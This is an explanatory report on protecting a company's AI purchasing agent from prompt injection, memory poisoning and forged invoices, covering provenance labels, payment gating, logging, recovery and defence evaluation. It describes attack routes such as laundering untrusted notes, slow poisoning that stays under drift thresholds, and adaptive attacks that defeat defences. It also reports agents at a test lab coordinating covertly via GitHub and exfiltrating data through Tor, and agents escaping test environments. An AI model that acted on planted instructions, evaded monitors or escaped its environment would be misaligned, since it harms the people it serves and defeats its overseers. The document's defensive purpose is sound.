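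Splitting work between agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database made the last agent also email the data to an outside address. This happened because the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the last agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The purchasing company could have the same problem if one agent reads invoices and another prepares payments, a separation that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for other good reasons.

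The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In one version, multi-CaMeL, one agent's instructions to another may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner cannot read the data that comes with them. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test attacks were probably not very strong.

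CaMeL and FIDES also depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. They don't protect against a backdoor in the model or a poisoned tool description, so the company still has to verify and pin the model and the tool descriptions. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can leak a secret through a branch that the program skips, because it updates labels only on the branch that runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies cover individual steps and cannot naturally express requirements about a whole run, for example that someone eventually reviews every invoice the agent sets aside.

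### How a stored note loses its origin

A label is useful only while it stays attached, and agents that keep notes can easily lose it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways this happens, which it calls *laundering*. Each could make a fraudster's account number look trustworthy to the purchasing agent.

An agent's summary can hide where its information came from. For example, an agent might read a forged letter and save the sentence "this supplier's account ends in 4471". The note now looks like something the agent worked out, and there may be no record linking it to the letter.

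A trusted tool can return text written by an outsider. If the company's internal document search returns a passage from the forged letter, the agent may give the passage the same trust label as the search tool.

A system that counts supporting items can treat repetition as confirmation. If a fraudster sends three emails from different addresses, all with the same new account number, the system will count three supporting items even though they all come from one person.

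Louck calls a defence *malleable* if an attacker can use such steps to raise an item's authority without any trusted person or system agreeing to it. If $D(x)$ is the level of authority that a defence gives to item $x$, and $\tau$ is now any sequence of laundering steps, a defence is safe from laundering only if

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsubseteq D(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \tau$$

In words, disguising an item must never give it more authority than it had before.

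Louck proved three theorems about this by having a computer check every reachable state of a small model of an agent's memory. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirmations to raise an item's authority. The first theorem is that any defence fails if it decides from an item's content, or from a link to its source that the attacker can break. The computer found a short attack in which an untrusted item is stored, paraphrased and then acted on. The second is that security fails unless the system fixes an item's origin when it writes the item. The third is that fixing the origin this way, together with strict rules for raising authority, is enough for security. With both in place, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states breaks the security condition.

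Because a real agent has thousands of notes, Louck extends the third theorem with a condition that every possible step preserves. The computer also checked this condition, but the argument that the result holds for a memory of any size is partly by hand. The second theorem shows only that this design fails without fixed origins, and a quite different design might not. The first theorem is probably the most useful for the purchasing company, because it explains why better screening or more careful record-keeping inside the agent would not have been enough.

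### A decision rule for payments

Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item by the channel it arrived on before the agent can rewrite the item. Only items from the user or a trusted tool can cause the agent to act, although it may still read items from outside. Anything the agent derives from an outside item is also treated as untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. The system also records its decisions in a hash chain.

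When the agent tries to do something consequential, ordinary software applies a fixed rule. For a payment, it works as follows:

1. Take the account number in the payment order.
2. If no untrusted item in memory put that number forward, allow the payment.
3. Otherwise, count the independent trusted sources that confirm this exact number. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
4. Otherwise, look for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment. If there is one, use it up and allow the payment.
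5. Otherwise, refuse.

The approval covers one tool, one account number and one amount, and works only once. If the account number changes after the clerk has approved the payment, the approval is void.

| Payment | Untrusted items behind the number | Trusted confirmations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice, with the number taken from the registry | None | Not needed | Allowed |
| Forged invoice in June, supported by a note the agent saved in March | The invoice and the note | None, since the registry has another number and the bank finds no match | Refused unless a user approves it |
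| Invoice supported by three emails with the same new number | The invoice and the emails | None | Refused unless a user approves it |
| Supplier that has really moved, before anyone updates the registry | The supplier's email | The bank's check of name and account | Refused unless a user approves it |
| The same supplier, after the accounts manager has phoned and updated the registry | The supplier's email | The registry and the bank | Allowed |

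Everyone in the responsibility table missed the forged invoice in June. With these limits in place, the agent can no longer use its old note to explain away the mismatch, because the note is treated as untrusted, like the March email it came from.

For bank accounts, the rule adds little to a program that holds any payment whose account number differs from the one in the registry. That program is stricter, since the rule lets a user's approval override the registry. The company should keep both. The rule is more valuable for details that no registry holds, such as the address where the agent sends signed contracts. A fraudster might try to change that address with one plausible email, and under the rule the agent would have to ask the user before using the new one.

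### How the rule performed in tests

Louck compared five defences on eight models from six companies. The tests involved payments, purchases, settings changes and data transfers. In the direct attack, the planted item kept its outside origin, while the disguised attacks used the three forms of laundering.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Genuine but unconfirmed actions carried out without asking |
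|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing each item's sources | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| CaMeL-style control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every genuine action that had proper confirmation, so Louck's rule didn't stop attacks simply by blocking every action. It also stopped all attacks in a longer test where agents used several tools in turn, and in one with Mem0, a memory system in commercial use that rewrites notes as it stores them. Without the defense, 62% and 50% of the attacks in those tests succeeded, respectively.

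The comparison puts the other defences at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. Louck wrote a simplified version of each type instead of running the published systems. The CaMeL-style version assumed that everything in memory was clean, so it did no better than no defence. This shows a real risk in adding long-term memory to such a design, but a CaMeL agent that treated its memory as untrusted would have done better. The zeros for Louck's rule follow almost directly from how it works when the labels are right, as they always were in these tests.

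Louck also tested the system with one part removed at a time, against attacks that ranged from blatant to carefully disguised. Without fixed origins, attacks succeeded between 22% and 44% of the time, as often as with no defence. Without the route for trusted confirmation, no attack succeeded, but the share of genuine tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log affected neither attack success nor task completion, because the log is meant to help investigators afterwards.

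### When labels or confirmations are wrong

These limits depend on the labels being correct when the system writes them. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory for small on-device agents that penalizes items of doubtful origin. Planted instructions succeeded about 80% of the time without this penalty and never with it. When the attacker forged the label to make the item appear to come from the agent itself, some attacks succeeded again.

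The purchasing company can mislabel items without any forgery. If IT staff register the supplier portal as a trusted tool, everything that suppliers type into it gets labeled as trusted. The label should depend on who could have written the text rather than who owns the software that delivers it.

Attackers can also take over a trusted source, which is why Louck's rule requires confirmation from two. In a test on three models, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source but succeeded in 67% of cases with two. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. Louck suggests three or more confirmations for large or irreversible payments.

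Two confirmations add little protection if both come from the same place. When two compromised sources belonged to one organisation, simply counting confirmations let 67% of attacks succeed. Treating the two as a single source stopped all the attacks, but someone has to specify which sources are connected. These connections may not be obvious in an accounts department. For example, the registry and the payment software may both copy account numbers from one master file every night, so a single false entry would produce two confirmations. It would be much better to use the registry and the supplier's bank as the two sources.

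The rule restricts only the agent's actions, so the agent may still repeat a fraudster's claim if the finance director asks which suppliers have changed banks this year. Louck accepts that such answers remain possible. The system shows where the claim came from, but the director might still pass it to a clerk who enters it in the registry by hand, which gives it the clerk's authority. The accounts manager therefore still needs to make the phone call, even when the request for a change comes from inside the company.

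The software also has to work out which stored item the number in a payment order came from. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade, for example by splitting the number across two emails. Louck proposes attaching the label to each value as it moves through the system, but has not fully built this.

### What gating costs

The checks themselves need little computing. Louck's rule takes about a millionth of a second per decision. Bhowmik found that four memory defences together, one of them based on provenance, increased token use by 4.5% when there was no attack. The provenance check never blocked anything in those tests, so they don't show how much overhead blocking adds. Keeping two models apart takes more computing. *Kairos* (2026) cites a figure of about 2.8 times the usual input tokens for CaMeL. The system in *Kairos* uses a fixed policy and consults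 a model only in doubtful cases, with an overhead of 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack.

Failure to complete legitimate tasks can be a bigger problem. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched on, it succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as without them. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 30% of harmless tasks across AgentDojo. The drop in completion rate seems to be smaller for stronger models. On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Paying an invoice follows the same steps every time, so the purchasing company would probably see a smaller drop than these averages.

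The remaining drawback is the demand on people's time. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured this for agents with long-term memory, using six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for invented companies. Outside documents contained 15 genuine details, such as a supplier's account, and 30 planted items. Motwani repeated this five times under three conditions: no defence, labels that the model could see but nobody enforced, and labels that the software enforced. The figures for people's time come from separate runs without planted items.

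| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed correctly without asking: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
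| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Four of the models were nearly safe when given the labels. But a company can't be sure in advance that its model will follow them, and the next version may behave differently, so enforcement is still worthwhile.

For the four models that followed the labels, enforcement also cost less than showing labels. Without enforcement, the memory system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic. The merged note became untrusted, so the agent asked the same question again. Just over half of Gemini's questions to the user were about something the user had already answered. The purchasing company should never let its agent merge trusted and untrusted notes.

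All six models ended at 86% because the 105 requests required 15 exchanges with the user, one for each genuine outside detail. After each exchange, the system stored the detail as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how many payments it makes. If the purchasing company pays 6,000 invoices a year and 60 suppliers change banks, it should expect about 60 exchanges, or one for every hundred payments.

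This is a first measurement on made-up tasks. The planted items followed fixed templates, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. Other designs can interfere much more with legitimate use. Motwani cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

Gating can even save time for a company that now approves every payment by hand. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues compared an agent that needed approval for every consequential action with one that needed it only when the labels broke a policy. With the model o3-mini, approvals fell from 48 to 32 for the same amount of completed work, and to 19 with FIDES.

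Labels also let a user approve a document once instead of approving each action based on it. An email with ten harmless tasks then needs only one approval. The company should not allow this for supplier emails, because one careless approval would mark everything in the email as trusted, including a false account number.

In Motwani's study, attacks succeeded under enforcement only when the user carelessly approved a bad request. When the simulated user approved one in ten bad requests, 4.7% of attacks on Llama succeeded, and when the user approved half, 15.3% did. The models that refused to use untrusted details produced no such requests, but they asked the user for the right detail instead, which is also risky. If the agent asks a clerk for a supplier's account number and the clerk copies it from the forged email, the system will store the fraudster's number as a trusted statement. The clerk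 should therefore be able to choose only from accounts that the accounts manager has already confirmed.

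## Watching for tampering and recovering from it

One careless approval can still let a fraud through. Suppose the forged invoice gives a new account number, and the agent explains the change by citing a false note saved in its memory on 3 March. A clerk approves the invoice on 12 June, and the company discovers the fraud on 10 July, when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. By then the note has been in the agent's memory for four months, and someone has to find out what else it has affected.

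### What to log

To trace the June payment back to the data behind it, an investigator needs five kinds of record.

| What to log | Entry for the June payment | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Every item the agent read, with its identifier and version | Invoice 8812; supplier record 207, version 4; note 52, version 1 | What could have influenced the payment |
| The origin label of each item | Invoice and note: outside email. Supplier record: registry | Which items could contain an outsider's claim |
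| Every item the agent wrote, and what it used to write it | Note 52, written on 2 April from note 31 and two warehouse receipts | Where a claim came from and where it went next |
| The model, system prompt and tool descriptions in use | The hash of each | Whether the agent itself had changed |
| Approvals | The clerk's name, the time, and the account number and amount on the screen | What the clerk could have known |

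The software that runs the agent, not the model, should write these entries. It can record exactly which items were in the model's context, but not which of them affected the model's decision, so the investigator should treat every item as a possible cause.

The order of events is much weaker evidence of contamination than a recorded link between items. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method that follows these links and does not treat a step as contaminated just because it came after a bad note. The method depends on complete and accurate logs, because a missing link can leave contaminated items in use and a false link can make the company discard good ones.

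The company should keep the log in a tamper-evident ledger that the agent can't write to. It also has to keep entries for a long time, because a planted note may stay unused for months. If it deleted entries after 90 days, the record of the 3 March write would be gone before the supplier complained.

### Telling drift from an attack

Monitoring might reveal tampering before a supplier complains. Software can compare this month's invoices with those from a normal month. The National Security Agency and its partners recommend comparisons of this kind but don't specify a statistic. One simple choice is the *population stability index*, which lenders use to check whether their loan applicants have changed. It sorts items into groups and compares the share in each group:

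$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of items in group $i$ in a normal month and $q_i$ is the share this month. As a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift.

Suppose the company receives 500 invoices a month. Normally 475 of them show the account number in the registry, 20 show no number and 5 show a different one. This month the figures are 450, 20 and 30, so the index is

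$$(0.90-0.95)\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.95} + (0.04-0.04)\ln\tfrac{0.04}{0.04} + (0.06-0.01)\ln\tfrac{0.06}{0.01} \approx 0.003 + 0 + 0.090 \approx 0.09$$

The rule of thumb shows little change even though there are six times as many mismatches, so the company should also count mismatches directly.

According to the joint guidance, such changes are more likely to be drift if they are gradual and more likely to be an attack if they are abrupt and dramatic, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly. This makes sense for an attacker who wants to ruin the model's performance, but a fraudster who wants one payment has good reason to change as little as possible. A single forged invoice raises the number of mismatches from 5 to 6 and the index to about 0.0004.

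Abrupt changes can also be harmless. For example, the 25 extra mismatches might all come from suppliers whose bank issued new account numbers after a merger.

Slow poisoning is a more serious problem for the rule. Suppose the company regularly fine-tunes its model on recent invoices, and a fraudster sends two or three more forgeries each month than the month before. The share of mismatches rises by half a percentage point a month, from 1% to 6% after ten months. If the company compares each month with the previous one, the index never exceeds about 0.002. If it compares the last month with the first, the index is 0.09. A fixed baseline therefore reveals slow poisoning much better, but the index is still just below the usual threshold.

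Mistaking slow poisoning for drift can make the poisoning worse. The agencies recommend dealing with drift by regularly retraining the model on the latest data, which would include the forgeries. The company should find out why the data has changed before training on it.

A dormant note causes no measurable change until the agent uses it. The note from March affected no payments in April or May, so no statistic based on payments could have revealed it. When it causes a payment, the change is abrupt, but an investigator who looks only at June's data will find the forged invoice and miss the note.

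The speed of a change can help the company decide how urgently to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to document in advance what drift looks like and where an attack could hide behind normal behaviour. The purchasing company could list harmless causes of mismatches, such as bank mergers, and say how staff should confirm each one.

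### The recovery procedure

After the supplier's call on 10 July, the company should work in this order:

1. *Stop payments.* Security staff withdraw the agent's access to the bank, and the company asks the bank to recall the June payment. Clerks pay urgent invoices by hand, using account numbers that the accounts manager has confirmed by phone.
2. *Freeze the stores.* Staff copy the agent's notes, the registry, the document store and the logs, and block further changes to them. Nobody deletes the false note yet, because it is evidence.
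3. *Find the first bad write.* The log leads from the payment to note 52, then to note 31 and the forged email of 3 March. Staff also search for other items that contain the same account number or came from the same sender, since the fraudster may have planted several.
4. *Trace everything derived from it.* Staff follow the log forward from the email to every note, summary and payment that used it, and keep all of these items out of the agent's reach while they examine them.
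5. *Restore a known good state.* The agent gets back its notes as they stood on 2 March. The registry was correct throughout, so it can stay as it is.
6. *Replay legitimate changes.* Staff restore genuine notes from the past four months, such as new delivery dates, by rebuilding them from their sources. They disconnect the payment tool first, since repeating the agent's work could otherwise pay suppliers twice.
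7. *Notify those affected.* The company tells the supplier what happened and when it will pay. It also contacts the bank, the police, and anyone to whom the agent passed the false account number.

Restoring the old notes works even if the log is incomplete, but the company then has to rebuild four months of useful notes. If the log is complete, the company can keep the current notes and remove only those that the trace identified. ETSI recommends, but does not require, having a known good state to return to. Without one, the company would have to rely entirely on its log.

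Freezing the stores is harder if agents have left notes in unexpected places. In a 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, agents under test used a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub as a message board to cooperate with other agents. SC Media reported that the institute's security tools detected data leaving a test environment through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then halted all evaluations, suspended access to four models across the organisation and contacted those affected, including GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents had acted on their own, not on tampered data. The purchasing company would still need to stop its agent first, then search beyond the agent's official memory, for example in shared folders and scheduled tasks.

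### Why deleting the first note is not enough

By July, the claim in the forged email has spread to several other items.

| Item | Made from | What the company should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email, 3 March | – | Keep it as evidence where the agent can't find it |
| Note 31: the supplier is changing banks | The email | Remove it from the agent's memory and keep a copy |
| Note 52: summary of the supplier's account and deliveries | Note 31 and two warehouse receipts | Withdraw it and rebuild it from the receipts |
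| Payment, 12 June | Note 52 and the forged invoice | Ask the bank to recall it |
| Note 60: account mismatch settled by paying | The payment | Withdraw it and don't rebuild it |

If staff delete only note 31, the agent can still find the fraudster's account number in note 52. It might also treat note 60 as a precedent when another supplier's account number doesn't match.

When a source is deleted, corrected or updated, existing memory systems often leave the affected items available to the agent. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items were still available after such changes. The paper's own method withdraws the source and everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can from unaffected sources and returns an item to use only after checking it. No affected item stays available, but this follows from the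 design and holds only if the records of what was derived from what are complete.

Much of the withdrawn material is not restored. On one of the two benchmarks, the method restored 45.1% of the items it classified as repairable after a source was corrected, but only 22.4% after a source was deleted. A company that has the correct information should therefore supply it, instead of only deleting the false note.

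Wang and colleagues tested recovery on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, and told each method which memories were faulty. Deleting every memory the agent had retrieved and then answering again gave a correct result in 34.0% of cases. Their tracing method, which also redid the affected steps, succeeded in 85.3%. However, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory. Redoing every step that could be redone reduced this to 7.1%, but took about four times as many calls to the model. The extra calls are well worth making for a company that has just lost a payment.

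These tests provide little evidence about cleaning up summaries, because the method keeps a derived memory if at least one trusted source supports it, and 141 of the 143 candidates passed. The two warehouse receipts would let Note 52 pass too, even though they don't mention a bank account. Removing this exception raised recovery to 88.0%, but the agent lost 1.4% of its harmless memories. The purchasing company should therefore withdraw any affected note that mentions an account, however many genuine sources it has.

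*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) takes a gentler approach, probing for suspicious memories and letting them fade while reinforcing the rest. According to the paper, poisoned memories are hard to remove selectively because they are often closely tied to useful knowledge. Gradual fading may suit an agent's general experience, but a false account number could misdirect another payment before it fades.

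Repairing the agent's memory can't bring the money back. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that reverses an agent's actions where possible and records the others as leaked effects. The system uses a fixed list of tools whose actions can be reversed, so it can't represent a refund that is reversible only until it settles. Payments to suppliers have the same problem. In guidance quoted by TinyFish, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency. The purchasing company could follow this advice by holding the first payment to any new account for a day, during which it could still cancel the payment.

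### Why poisoned weights are harder to undo

Staff can find and remove a false note because it has an identifier, a date and a source. Deleting a poisoned example after training does not change the model, because the example has already affected many of the model's weights. The weights also don't show which example changed them.

Tracing doesn't narrow the search much either. The agent uses its weights for every decision, so the poisoned model could have affected any payment or note since the company installed it. If the backdoor has a known trigger, staff can start with invoices that contain it. Otherwise they may have to recheck everything.

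If the poison was in the company's fine-tuning data, the project team can discard the fine-tuned model, remove the bad invoices and fine-tune the original again. This works only if the company kept the original model and the signed list of invoices. If the original model was poisoned, the company has to return to an earlier version or choose another model.

Repairing the weights directly is less reliable. The National Security Agency and its partners say their advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data doesn't apply to a finished model. *MEMOREPAIR* uses separate "unlearning" methods for skills stored in weights. These methods need examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't easily provide examples of what to forget.

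### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents involving AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the term the US government now prefers for AI. The guidance followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

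| Stage | Practices | What they could mean for the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | Limit the agent's access and rehearse a recovery |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Count account mismatches and keep the agent away from the log |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Freeze the stores and stop payments |
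| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Test the restored agent before it can pay anyone |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the supplier, the bank and the authorities |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident. The footnote doesn't mention plainly worded false notes, so it is unclear how the June payment would be classified.

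NIST plans to deal with attacks separately. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classed prompt injection and data poisoning as cybersecurity incidents and proposed updating NIST's response guidance to cover them. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed that update as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until the update appears, the purchasing company can use the order of the ten practices but has to work out for itself how to trace and repair its agent's data.

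Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. This seems only partly fair, because the guidance's practices include coordinating with affected parties, and the agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the guidance addresses the organisations whose agents cause the harm, and because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to a prompt answer.

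In September, Australia's prime minister rebuked OpenAI for responding slowly after one of its agents targeted an Australian government site (Jones, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*). Companies can also prepare for being the victim of such an incident. In a self-check, the security training organisation SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

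In the purchasing case, one victim is the supplier, which may not be able to pay its own staff. The company should give the supplier a named contact on the first day and not make it wait for the investigation to finish.

### Who can stop the agent and declare its data clean

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects once they know the risks. Their involvement makes sense for restarting, but waiting for an executive to stop a purchasing agent could use up the time in which the bank might still recall a payment. A false alarm only delays a few invoices. Any accounts clerk or member of the security staff should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, and shouldn't be blamed if the alarm is false.

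Software should also be able to stop the agent. The agencies recommend writing a policy that sets out responses to defined situations and enforcing it automatically. For example, the payment software could suspend the agent after two attempts in a day to pay accounts missing from the registry. Saul also recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what the organisation can isolate without interrupting its normal work, and the consequences of doing nothing.

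Declaring the data clean takes more evidence. One question in the SANS self-check is whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. The company can come close to proof for the supplier registry by comparing it with a signed earlier version and checking every change since. For the model, a matching hash can't rule out a backdoor that was there from the start. The company can usually say only that it found nothing wrong with the agent's notes, so restoring notes from before the attack is safer than certifying the current ones.

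Someone who did not carry out the repair should first check the evidence. The accounts manager, as data custodian, should then declare the registry and notes clean, and the head of IT should do the same for the model, system prompt and tool descriptions. If the accounts manager's approvals are under investigation, an outside auditor should take the manager's place. The finance director can then decide whether to restart the agent. At first, the agent should only prepare payments, which staff should check against the registry and send themselves.

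## Testing the controls and judging the evidence

Before the finance director lets the repaired agent send payments again, the board may ask an auditor whether the agent's controls would stop another fraud. It would not be enough for the project team to show that no attack succeeded in its tests, because an agent that refused to pay any invoice would have produced the same result.

### Which results to ask for

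Louck measured this trade-off by having language models score stored items for malice from 0 to 100 and varying the score at which the software blocked an action. Only a threshold of 0 stopped every disguised attack, and it also blocked every legitimate action. At 5, 3.7% of attacks succeeded, but only a third of legitimate actions went through. At 75, every legitimate action went through, but so did 25.9% of attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these attack rates, depending on the threshold it chose.

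An auditor should therefore ask for at least six results.

| Result | What to measure for the purchasing agent | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of forged invoices that lead to a wrong payment, with and without the control | Testing only well-known attacks |
| Utility without an attack | Share of genuine invoices that the agent pays correctly and on time | Reporting only that the agent is no worse than before |
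| Utility under attack | The same share in batches that contain a forgery | Leaving out batches that the agent refused to process |
| False positives | Share of genuine invoices and notes that the control flags | Giving a general accuracy score instead |
| Delay | Extra time before a genuine payment goes out | Counting only computing time |
| Human confirmations | Approval requests and questions to staff per 100 payments | Counting only approval requests |

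*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) explains two of these problems. Comparing a defended system with the undefended one can hide that both work badly, so testers should also report how many tasks the agent gets right. Many papers score detectors by AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks poisoned items above clean ones. But a company using a detector has to choose a cut-off, and at that cut-off a detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks or flag many harmless items.

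Counting only approval requests can understate how much of a user's time an agent takes up. When Motwani enforced origin labels, Llama 4 Maverick triggered about 10 approval requests per 100 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 triggered none. But in 12% of requests, Claude asked the user for a detail it already had.

The verdict on a control can change when its effects on the agent's work are measured as well as its effect on attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules enforced outside the model. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The agent ran on a small model, so the purchasing company's figures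 would differ, but the company would want to know attack success, task completion and model calls before buying.

The board can also ask how much protection a control adds for each extra false alarm. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) calculated this for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. One simple defence lowered the attack success rate by 11.7 percentage points for each percentage point of harmless requests refused, while a stronger defence with several layers lowered it by only 2.9 points.

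### Reading a result of zero

If none of 192 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be above zero. A *95% Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. Its limits are the rates that lie exactly 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. When none of $n$ attacks succeeds, the observed rate is 0 and the upper limit $p$ satisfies

$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

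Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} \approx \frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

| Attacks tried, with none successful | Upper limit of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 13.8% |
| 96 | 3.8% |
| 192 | 2.0% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

A true rate of 2% would mean two wrong payments for a company that receives 100 forged invoices a year.

One of Louck's zeros for the rule based on origin labels, 0 out of 192, combines 24 trials on each of eight models. A company that uses only one of these models might conclude from that model's 24 trials that its own upper limit is 13.8%. The combined figure is reasonable for Louck's rule because ordinary software enforces it in the same way for every model, but it would be misleading for a defence that relies on the model's judgement.

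The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same forged invoice 192 times provides much less evidence than sending 192 different ones. An auditor should therefore ask how many distinct attacks the testers used. For example, Motwani planted 150 items per model, but they came from only 108 distinct documents.

An attack success rate of zero is also weak evidence for a control if the attacks fail without it. In one of Narisetty and colleagues' three groups of tasks, no attack succeeded even on the undefended agent. The researchers checked a typical case and found that the agent had read the planted instruction and ignored it, apparently because its task was only to read and summarise. Progent's zero on the same tasks therefore doesn't show whether Progent stops attacks.

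Even a very large test supports the upper limit only for attacks like those in the test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against attempts to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.03% for attempts to extract secrets, but that limit can't be applied to forged invoices.

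Thousands of similar tests would add little for a program that compares account numbers with the registry, since it does the same thing each time. The auditor would learn more by reading the program's code and asking what happens when the registry is wrong.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because their designers had tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each defence. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

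The share of forged invoices that get through in practice could be lower than 90%, because the researchers had considerable computing resources and a fraudster may not. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that the 12 defences worked within the model or tried to recognise malicious text. Controls that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model have not yet been tested as thoroughly. They may resist attacks better, but their low attack success rates also come mostly from fixed tests.

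Some later papers report fixed and adaptive attacks separately. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences with the best results on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, from a subset described as vulnerable, so the 50% figure can't be applied to attacks in general. *PIArena* (2026) found that attack success against one defence rose from 4% with a standard attack to 86% with one that adjusted its strategy. Only one of the detectors it tested kept attack success low, and that detector reduced utility to 15% on average.

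Repeated attempts can also defeat a defence. In the jailbreak study, the layered defence failed on 11 of 100 harmful requests in a fixed test. When the attacker had ten attempts, it failed on 48 if the attacker could learn from the replies and on 41 if the attacker never saw a reply. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from repetition. A fraudster who never hears back from the purchasing agent can still send it ten different invoices, so the auditor should ask how often attacks succeed within ten attempts as well as on the first.

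An adaptive test can be too weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. A real attacker could use the standard attack, so 4.2% is the better estimate of the risk. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adaptive attack, on one small model.

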